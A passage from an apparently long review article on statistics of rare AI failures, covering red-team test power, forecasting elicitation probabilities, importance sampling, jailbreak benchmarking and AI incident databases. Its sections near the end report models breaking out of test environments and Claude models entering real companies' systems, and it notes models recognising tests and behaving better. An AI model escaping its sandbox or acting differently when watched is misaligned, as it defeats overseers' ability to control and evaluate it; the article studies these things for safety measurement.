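Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep the full result, report how few cases could overturn it, and be more cautious about applying it elsewhere. Konrad and Kuschnig suggest finding out why the influential cases differ and, if the conclusion depends on them, publishing the results with and without them. A safety team can therefore still say that B prevented more harm in this record, but its evidence that B will prevent more harm next year depends on the few events the check identifies.

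### Removing a case or a whole episode

All these analyses remove single households, votes or countries. If several cases have a common cause, removing them one at a time can hide how much the result depends on that cause. For example, a 40-month record might contain 38 loss differentials with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, plus a two-month episode with a differential of 101 in each month.

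| Periods removed | t |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| One month of the episode | 1.4 |
| Both months of the episode | 6.2 |

Removing one month of the episode makes B's lead look weaker, because the other month still inflates the standard error. Only removing both reveals B's steady lead in ordinary periods. The stepwise method fails here too, because removing either extreme month lowers t. If it searches for the removal that raises t most, it starts with an ordinary month in which B did badly.

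Counting removals can also make a result look sturdier than it is. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs with one underlying cause. If a monitor's lead came entirely from those runs, erasing the lead might take several removals, even though only one episode supported it. The Progresa re-analysis has a similar weakness. It removed individual households, but the researchers had assigned whole villages to the programme, so it does not show how many villages the result depends on.

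Biologists face the same choice of unit. *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?* (Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick, 2023) compares gene activity in healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. Analysts summarise such differences by listing the groups of related genes that stand out most. Removing one cell out of more than 1,000 changed two or three of the top ten groups. Cells from the same person resemble one another, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. Shiffman and colleagues therefore extended the method to pooled samples, which combine many cells from one source.

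A safety team could pool incidents into episodes in the same way, using rules it sets before looking at the losses. It would then remove each episode in turn, then each pair, and record the smallest number of episodes whose removal changes which monitor does better. Influence scores are less accurate with fewer episodes, but the team can then calculate the effect of every removal exactly.

Research on stock returns shows how much one episode can matter. In 2008, two economists re-examined variables that earlier studies had used to predict how much more shares would earn than safe assets. Most models based on these variables had performed poorly for over 30 years. Many had been statistically significant earlier only because of the years up to and including the oil shock of 1973–1975, especially the shock itself. A forecaster who looked only at the full record could have mistaken success in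 those years for a lasting ability to predict returns.

The decades after the shock made it possible to test whether the models worked in new conditions, which removing data cannot do. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) repeated the exercise with data up to the end of 2021 and tested 29 newer variables from 26 papers. More than a third were no longer significant, even though the data still included the years in which researchers had discovered them. Half of the rest performed poorly at forecasting returns outside the data used to fit the models. A few variables still worked reasonably well.

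## Experiments on rare failures of AI models

Controlled tests can supply new evidence, whereas removing cases from a record only shows which cases a result depends on. A developer can run a model on 500 prompts or 500,000, give two monitors the same outputs to review, and repeat a run that went wrong to see whether it goes wrong again. The model stays the same throughout these tests, while the incidents in a five-year record would come from many different models.

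Rare failures are still hard to measure this way. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but ten billion prompts from real users would include about a hundred.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a developer runs a model on 520 prompts and sees no failures. Does the model fail once in 1,000 prompts, or half as often? If the prompts are independent, the probability of a clean test is 0.999^520, or 59%, at the higher rate and 0.9995^520, or 77%, at the lower one. The likelihood ratio divides the probability at the higher rate by the probability at the lower rate, which gives 0.77. If the model fails exactly once, the ratio is

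(520 × 0.001 × 0.999^519) / (520 × 0.0005 × 0.9995^519) = 1.54

A likelihood ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. Both a clean test and a single failure are weak evidence about which rate is right. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should give the higher rate a 44% chance after a clean test and 61% after one failure.

The example comes from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a software security company. The next table shows the same calculation for other pairs of rates, again with 520 prompts. Ratios above 1 are evidence for the higher rate.

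| Rates compared | Failures expected | Ratio after no failures | Ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 5.2 and 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.52 and 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.05 and 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When the two failure rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, a single failure favours the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a model with the higher rate would probably have failed about five times. When they are 0.01% and 0.005%, a test with no failures gives almost no evidence about which rate is correct. One failure can favour the higher rate by at most a factor of 2, because that rate is only twice the lower one.

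The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. A test with no failures favours the lower of two rates by a factor of 10 after 458 prompts if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 4,602 prompts if they are 0.1% and 0.05%, and about 46,000 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) say that ordinary sampling is prohibitively expensive for estimating failure rates precisely at 99.999% reliability.

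Finding no failures in 520 prompts, though, only rules out a failure rate above 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. Kaur recommends publishing that upper limit instead of just reporting that no harmful outputs occurred. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of a certain kind of dishonesty in 2,800 runs. By the same calculation, that result is compatible with a rate of up to one in 935.

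Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit for one. The number of prompts per model for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate in a test that looks only for a reduction, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model, or about 4,670 if the test looks for changes in both directions. A fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 37,000. Kaur estimates that 520 prompts give only 23% power to detect the fall from 1%, and that none of eight widely used test sets reaches 80%. These figures depend on the assumed failure rates and the size of each test set, not on the quality of its prompts.

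The formula assumes that the two models' results are independent. Testing both models on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed if the models tend to fail on the same ones. In the most favourable case, where the better model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails, about 1,350 prompts would be enough to detect the fall from 1%.

All these calculations count failures regardless of severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety test sets and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity.

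### Attack success and evidence

A red-team method that breaks a model 90% of the time sounds more informative than a list of prompts that rarely does. Kaur shows that this depends on how often the method would also break an acceptably safe model. If an attack campaign succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against an acceptable one, the likelihood ratio after n failed campaigns is

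[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

If an attack campaign succeeds with probability q₁ = 0.9 against an unsafe model and q₀ = 0.1 against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign favours the acceptable model by a factor of 9. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence if the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable model on 0.05%. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, even five failed campaigns give a factor of only 7.6, although the attack works just as often against unsafe models. A single success is even less informative, since it favours the unsafe model by a factor of only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, not as estimates for any published method.

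The attack success rate therefore does not measure how strong a result is as evidence. A developer can measure q₁ by running the method on a model known to have the problem. Measuring q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. The measured q₁ will also be too high for a model that recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

### Showing that a failure is possible

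A catastrophic failure can be much stronger evidence that a model can fail this way than the likelihood ratio of 1.54 suggests. Suppose a red team reproduces a failure, using a procedure that has only a 1% chance of reporting a reproduced failure when the model is incapable of it. The finding favours "capable" over "incapable" by a factor of up to 100. A clean test is only weak evidence that the model is incapable, because a capable model that fails very rarely would usually pass too. Kaur warns against comparing the factor of 100 with the 0.77 from the clean test, since they concern different questions.

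One reproduced case can justify fixing a flaw or delaying a release, but it does not show how often the model fails or whether a rival model fails less often. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also distinguish finding a failure from estimating its probability.

Reproducing a failure also helps in comparing red-team methods. In the earlier example of 40 prompts, one method found a catastrophic failure that the other missed, and the t-statistic was 1 however severe the failure. The developer can now rerun both methods from the start. Suppose one method finds the failure in all four of its campaigns and the other in none of its four. If the methods were equally good at finding it, a split this complete would occur by chance only 2 times in 70, or 3% of the time. This is convincing evidence about one failure of one model, but it provides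 no evidence about which method will find the next, unrelated failure.

### Forecasting from the ten highest elicitation probabilities

A test without failures may still contain near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, measures these with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a specified unwanted output. If a tester tries two queries once each, the model may refuse both, even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

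They use these probabilities to forecast the worst query among many more than they tested:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, estimate the share of all queries that would score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of those shares.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

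Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that the top scores from many distributions lie close to such a line. On the line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.7 (0.2%) for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.8 (1.7%) for 100,000.

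In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method, which fitted a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

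| | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts from the top ten were within a factor of 10. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so they accounted for most of the average error.

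Jones and colleagues warn that using only ten queries makes the forecasts sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. In the invented example, if the ten highest scores from 1,000 queries lie exactly on the line, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 1.7%. Replacing only the highest elicitation probability, about 1 in 10,000, with 1 in 100 raises the forecast to 59%. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, the average error was 0.80 powers of ten for single test sets, but 0.38 when they averaged the forecasts from many random sets.

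They also used the forecasts to choose between two red-team methods. One used a cheap model to write attack queries, and the other used a better model that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. In 63% of 223 settings, the forecasts correctly identified which method would find the query with the higher elicitation probability on the same budget. Always picking the method that was more often better would have been right in 54%. When the methods' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

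Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum studied cases where later use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks. They split the forecast error into random noise, curvature in what should be a straight line, and the effect of the missing queries. The noise tends to make forecasts too high, which fits the finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low. The missing queries always make forecasts too low, and no method can correct for this if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

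In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially effective kind. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. In another experiment, they took real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits it better. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the experiment with the rare prompts, but it helps only with kinds of prompt that the developer can include in training.

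### Estimating rare outputs with an altered model

Elicitation probabilities take a lot of computation to measure when an unwanted output can take many forms. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the probability of one fixed piece of text. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sampled five models' answers to 313 harmful requests, with 10,000 answers per request, and had another model judge them.

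| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of tries can change which model looks safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 tries it had given harmful answers to more.

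The last column depends heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to 63% of the requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model evaluated the answers.

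To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability from the altered model

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. For example, if 10% of the altered model's answers are harmful and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each one, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. In that case, 1,000 answers from the altered model would include about 100 harmful ones, while 1,000 from the original would probably include none. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

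Because these estimates take less computation, Angell and colleagues could test 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of almost every request. Paraphrasing often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request, it raised Phi-4's estimated probability from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A low failure rate on one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings of the same request.

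An average of weights has the same weakness as an average loss differential, because one large value can dominate it. A clear example comes from Reichherzer and colleagues, who studied versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, that developers might train to write more secure code. They reversed the effect of that training, and often went further, until insecure code became common. From about 1,000 outputs at that point, they estimated the original failure rate first with importance sampling, and then by measuring how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate was changing and extending that slope back to the original model. The second approach refines a method from Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

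Of 41 estimates made by extending the slope, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. The next table shows four of the rarest failures in the harder coding tasks. It gives each estimate as a multiple of the directly counted rate, so 1 is an exact match, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | Direct rate (failures counted) | Extending the slope | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
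| A | 0.012% (21) | 1.31 (0.75–2.31) | 0.013 (0.008–0.020) |
| B, after 8 training steps | 0.010% (5) | 0.86 (0.38–2.42) | 11 (0.19–52) |
| B, after 9 training steps | 0.008% (8) | 0.12 (0.06–0.26) | 0.04 (0.02–0.09) |
| C | 0.009% (18) | 1.86 (1.15–3.07) | 0.80 (0.50–1.33) |

After eight training steps on task B, a single rare failure with a very large weight made the importance-sampling estimate 11 times too high. On task A, the altered model never produced the programs that caused the original model's failures, so the estimate was 77 times too low. Its interval was still narrow because, as with monitor B's perfect record, the data lacked the large values that would have widened it.

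Extending the slope avoided the worst of these errors, but it assumes a linear trend that may not hold outside the range tested. It also requires access to the model before and after training, and Reichherzer and colleagues tried it only on short pieces of code. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general framework, but Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measured the readability of simple stories, not safety failures.

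### Scoring the estimates

When two methods estimate the same rare failure rates, the choice of loss can decide which one looks better. Suppose one method's estimates are always 10 times too high and another's are always 5 times too low. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses in which a number α sets how much worse it is to underestimate. The loss for an estimate p of a true rate q is

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

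where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. They multiply the result by q^(α − 2), so that an error by a given factor counts about equally for common and rare failures. With a negligible ε, the two methods compare as follows.

| | 10 times too high | 5 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 (both directions equally bad) | 2.96 | 1.37 |
| α = 2 (underestimates worse) | 1.40 | 2.39 |

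The best method also changed with α in Parulekar and Liu's experiments. They compared a new estimation method with three older ones on language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than those in commercial use. With α = 1.5, the new method did best on two of the models and about as well as the strongest older method on the third. With α = 2, that older method did best because it tended to overestimate. A developer screening for catastrophic failures might prefer it for that reason, but a developer with limited time to investigate alarms might not.

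Even when the loss is finite, one case can decide the comparison. With α = 2 and Parulekar and Liu's value of ε, estimating a one-in-a-billion failure rate as zero gives a loss of about 3,000. Estimating it at a tenth of its true value gives a loss of 6.7, so one zero estimate adds as much loss as about 450 tenfold underestimates.

The "true" rates are also uncertain. Parulekar and Liu took them from an earlier study that ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A failure with a rate of one in a billion would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so its estimated rate has a standard error of 48%. They therefore repeated the comparison without the least reliable cases and found that the new method's advantage came mainly from the rarest failures.

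### Many successful attacks, one weakness

The calculations for clean tests assume independent prompts, but test designers often write many prompts from one template. If a test contains groups of m similar prompts, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. If no failures occur in the test, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1.9% instead of 0.57%. Kaur cautions that this shortcut is only approximate.

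The same problem can make a red-team method look far more productive than it is. Suppose a method finds 100 successful attacks that are small variations on one idea. If a single repair would stop them all, they show only one weakness, and another method that found three unrelated weaknesses may be more useful. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reduces the count according to how many building blocks the attacks share. For attacks that are equally weighted and equally similar to one another, its formula is the one above, with similarity in place of correlation. A hundred attacks with a similarity of 0.5 then count as about two, and identical attacks count as one. The measure ignores building blocks that every attack contains, so it can still overstate the evidence if all the attacks work because of one of those blocks.

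Repeated searches may also be less independent than they seem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines whether different defences fail against the same attacks. In an earlier version, searches against different defences used the same random numbers and could repeat one another, so a comparison of the defences partly measured that shared randomness. The corrected version gave every search its own random numbers, and at most 2% of the resulting prompts matched.

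Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial when the attacker adapts each prompt to the previous answer, because the prompts are not independent attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing how many attempts each attack received, and how they were arranged, reversed the ranking of two attacks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the success rate of every variant of an attack, along with the best and average rates and the share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeds. If 20 variants each succeed on 10% of the prompts, that share is 10% when they all succeed on the same prompts but could reach 100% when they succeed on different ones.

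## What records of real AI incidents can support

Experiments measure failures that a developer thought to look for. Records of real incidents also include failures that nobody planned for, and the harm they caused. However, most public records start from news reports, so the number of entries depends on journalists, editors and software as well as on how AI systems behave.

### From news reports to incident counts

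The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. Members of the public submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which submissions describe an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions and 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors sent 84% of the submissions, so the database partly reflects what a fairly small group reads.

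The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. Language models sort clusters of articles from a news-tracking service into incidents that caused harm, hazards that could have caused harm, and unrelated news. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it.

The MIT tracker grades incidents that the AI Incident Database has collected. As Giudici and colleagues describe, each incident gets three ratings from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. The three ratings cover direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, which makes 30 ratings per incident. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

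The databases also merge reports differently. Editors of the AI Incident Database attach later articles to an existing entry by hand. The OECD software processes news in a moving four-day window, so it may treat articles published further apart as separate incidents. For example, it could count a lawsuit filed six months after a death as a second incident. Serious incidents tend to stay in the news longest, so the window probably inflates their number the most.

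Many incidents never reach a database because someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system contributed to it, record it and tell someone else. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims to be reported easily. As an example of harm that goes unreported, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country until its owner quietly replaces it.

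### How few cases can lie behind a rising count

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. An analyst who counted entries would have reported a nearly tenfold rise from only four cases.

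The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. A single entry can cover many people, so a language model estimated how many instances of harm each one described. The estimated total rose from 2 for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. Scoring incident predictors against this total would in effect test them on those two entries.

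Even a real increase in cases doesn't show that AI systems have become more dangerous, because the number of people using them has also grown. Mengesha and colleagues therefore also estimate exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could occur. They combined OpenAI's figures with web traffic data to estimate how many conversations about suicide or self-harm people in the US had with chatbots.

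| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful or inadequate reply | 60% | 33% |

Total harm rose by two-thirds, while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. These numbers are rough because OpenAI had measured bad replies in conversations it considered challenging, and Mengesha and colleagues applied the same share to all such conversations on all platforms, which probably makes the totals too high. When they simulated the effect of errors in their estimates, they found a 59% chance that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that harm per conversation had risen without a fall in exposure, and a 32% chance that the data did not fit any clear pattern.

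They could not classify the trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams because there is no good estimate of exposure. Attackers do not announce their attacks, and failed attacks usually go unreported.

### Self-driving cars in two records

Self-driving cars are a useful exception because California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days and to disclose the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, which uses methods from disease surveillance, compared these reports with entries in the AI Incident Database.

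The monthly counts in the two records had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never made it statistically significant. The study also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once using the database and once using the California reports. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

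In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions in the California reports, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. But the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the next six months, which the study attributes to press coverage. A forecaster who correctly predicted that Cruise's cars would have fewer collisions could have scored badly against the database.

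Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles, which gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell over the period, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The rate is also doubtful because the incidents come from several places and the miles only from California.

The study concludes that a statistical model cannot determine the state of a risk from news-based counts alone. It recommends that people who know the technology make that judgement, using the counts as one input. For example, an expert could use the database entries to work out when Cruise began to expand in California and when it left.

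### When severity depends on the grading

The same study shows that a trend in severity can be fragile. It covers 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, of which 33 were graded "negligible", 39 "minor", 3 "substantial" and none "severe". To track severity over time, the study weighted these grades 1, 3, 10 and 50 and added up the weights for each month. The monthly total rose by 0.011 a month, which is weak evidence of a trend (p = 0.078).

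The three substantial incidents were a wildfire case involving the navigation app Waze, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and the Cruise accident. Only the last was an accident involving a driverless car. Two well-known fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, have lower grades. The study took its grades from a field about impact on national security, which does not measure injuries.

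Changing a few grades has a large effect on the trend. The table shows approximate results using the study's own weights.

| Incidents and grades used | Change in weighted severity per month |
|---|---|
| As published | +0.011 |
| Without the three substantial incidents | +0.009 |
| With the two fatal crashes graded severe | −0.006 |

The three substantial incidents make up 17% of the total weight and contribute little to the trend, partly because they are spread over several years. The two fatal crashes affect the trend much more. Both happened in the first half of the record, so giving them a weight of 50 would change the trend in severity from rising to falling. A safety programme that began in 2019 would then look helpful instead of harmful.

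Giudici and colleagues instead measured how concentrated severity is. For each kind of harm, they counted the incidents at each severity rating from 1 to 5 and used the counts to calculate a version of the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality. Environmental harm had the highest value, at 0.461, and malicious content the lowest, at 0.359.

The index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five ratings, not how severe they are. If every incident had the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm, the index would be 0.462, whether that rating was 1 or 5. Nearly all incidents have the lowest rating for environmental harm, so the index for that category is not evidence that a few disasters cause most environmental harm. On another measure in the study, which rises with severity, environmental harm ranks last and malicious content ranks first for direct harm.

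Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity, but suggest it may help identify kinds of harm that deserve a closer look. Their results do not show what share of all harm the worst ten incidents caused, which would require a measure of the damage from each incident, such as money lost or people injured.

### A power law for attention

An estimate of the tail index of harm would need the same information. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) fits a power law to the number of news reports about each AI incident in a very large collection, so it measures attention rather than harm. A chatbot's rude answer to a celebrity may get hundreds of reports, while a faulty benefits system that harms thousands of people gets one.

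RiskNet groups 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. The average incident has 4.9 reports, 30% have only one, and about 3.5% have more than 20. Zhang and colleagues give the exponent of the power law as 2.53, next to a graph of the cumulative tail, but do not specify which of two curves it describes:

- If it describes the cumulative tail, the share of incidents with more than x reports falls as 1/x^2.53. The tail index is then 2.53 and the variance is finite.
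- If it describes the density, the share of incidents with exactly x reports falls as 1/x^2.53. The cumulative tail then falls as 1/x^1.53, so the tail index is 1.53 and the variance is infinite.

A rough calculation favours the density. The reported standard deviation across all incidents is 8.99. If the power law holds for incidents with more than 20 reports and stops at 151, the largest number in the data, the standard deviation would be about 9 with a tail index of 1.53 and about 7 with an index of 2.53.

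The maximum of 151 is suspiciously low. With so many incidents, the largest should have about 400 reports if the index is 2.53 and about 2,800 if it is 1.53. For each of two similarity measures, the software compared each report with only the 150 most similar ones, so it would probably have split a story with thousands of reports into several incidents. In a test on 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups.

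The rule for merging reports had an even larger effect. RiskNet adds a report to an incident only if it matches every report already there. Zhang and colleagues first tried a looser rule, which grouped two reports together if both matched a third. That rule put more than 260,000 reports into a single incident.

### Three forecasts of deepfake incidents

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* also forecast incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The AI Incident Database had 296 such incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Very few were from before 2023, and then the number rose sharply, averaging 13.2 a month in the last eight months. The study used three standard methods on the same data to forecast the next 12 months.

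| Method | What it assumes about the surge | Incidents per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | It has peaked and will fade | 2.6 | 0–6 |
| ARIMA | It has settled at a new, higher level | 8.8 | 5–12 |
| Prophet | It will continue | 16.4 | 12–21 |

The highest forecast is more than six times the lowest. The intervals for the Gaussian process and Prophet do not overlap, so at least one of them must greatly understate the uncertainty. The average of the three forecasts is 9.3, but the study recommends planning for several scenarios instead of relying on that figure.

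The disagreement is understandable because the record contains only one surge in deepfake incidents, which isn't enough to show whether such surges usually fade, level off or continue.

Once the 12 months are over, the actual counts could show which forecast was closest, but they would be an imperfect test of how well the methods predict harm. The study counts an academic demonstration and a multimillion-dollar fraud equally. A single famous case, such as the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift in January 2024, can also set off a burst of press attention that leads people to report many more incidents. Because the loss is squared error, one such month could determine which method scores best.

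### Four cybersecurity incidents with one cause

Developers can give much more detail than the press. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed a disclosure by OpenAI that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The incidents comprised six of 141,006 runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026).

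The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four incidents therefore became public within six weeks, although at least one was much older. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden cluster, partly because people had started looking.

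These incidents show that a model that believes it is in a simulation can break into a real company's systems, and that a misconfigured test can give it the opportunity. Investigators can also study the causes if they have access to transcripts and staff, and Anthropic has agreed to give METR both for an independent investigation.

The rate of such incidents is much less certain. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000. Four incidents in the 481 million transcripts of the later, wider search is one in 120 million, a rate about 2,600 times lower. The first search covered runs in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, while the second included many kinds of transcript in which it probably could not. An estimate of how often a model misbehaves once it has an open connection should divide by the number of runs that really had one. That rate still would not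 apply to Anthropic's customers, because the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

The four incidents with a shared misconfiguration count as only one observation of how often outside partners misconfigure their tests, because a single partner built all the evaluations involved. They provide more information about how Claude models behave once connected, because four different models were involved. But the models come from one developer, and each had been told that it was in a simulation. The formula for similar prompts gives a rough idea of how much these similarities reduce the information. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, four incidents carry about as much information as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6, independent ones. The correlation here is unknown, and four incidents are too few to estimate it.

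The exact count hardly matters for choosing between two monitors, because there are at most four severe incidents with separate causes here. A comparison based only on which monitor did better in each incident needs at least six.

### Do earlier scores predict later incidents?

A direct test of an incident predictor would check evaluation scores or a risk index published in advance against later incidents. For example, it could measure whether models with worse safety scores later had more incidents per million conversations, or more severe ones. None of the incident studies described so far does this.

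The closest study is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which examines companies' warnings instead of evaluation scores. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that matter to the business. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three public databases and found 1,901 incidents for which the company involved had filed reports both before and after. They used language models to sort the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company had warned of the relevant type before each incident.

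Companies had named the type of risk beforehand for 852 of the incidents, or 45%. The figure was 67% for system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% for broad social harms, such as damage to democratic processes. For half of the incidents, the company did not name the type of risk before or after the incident.

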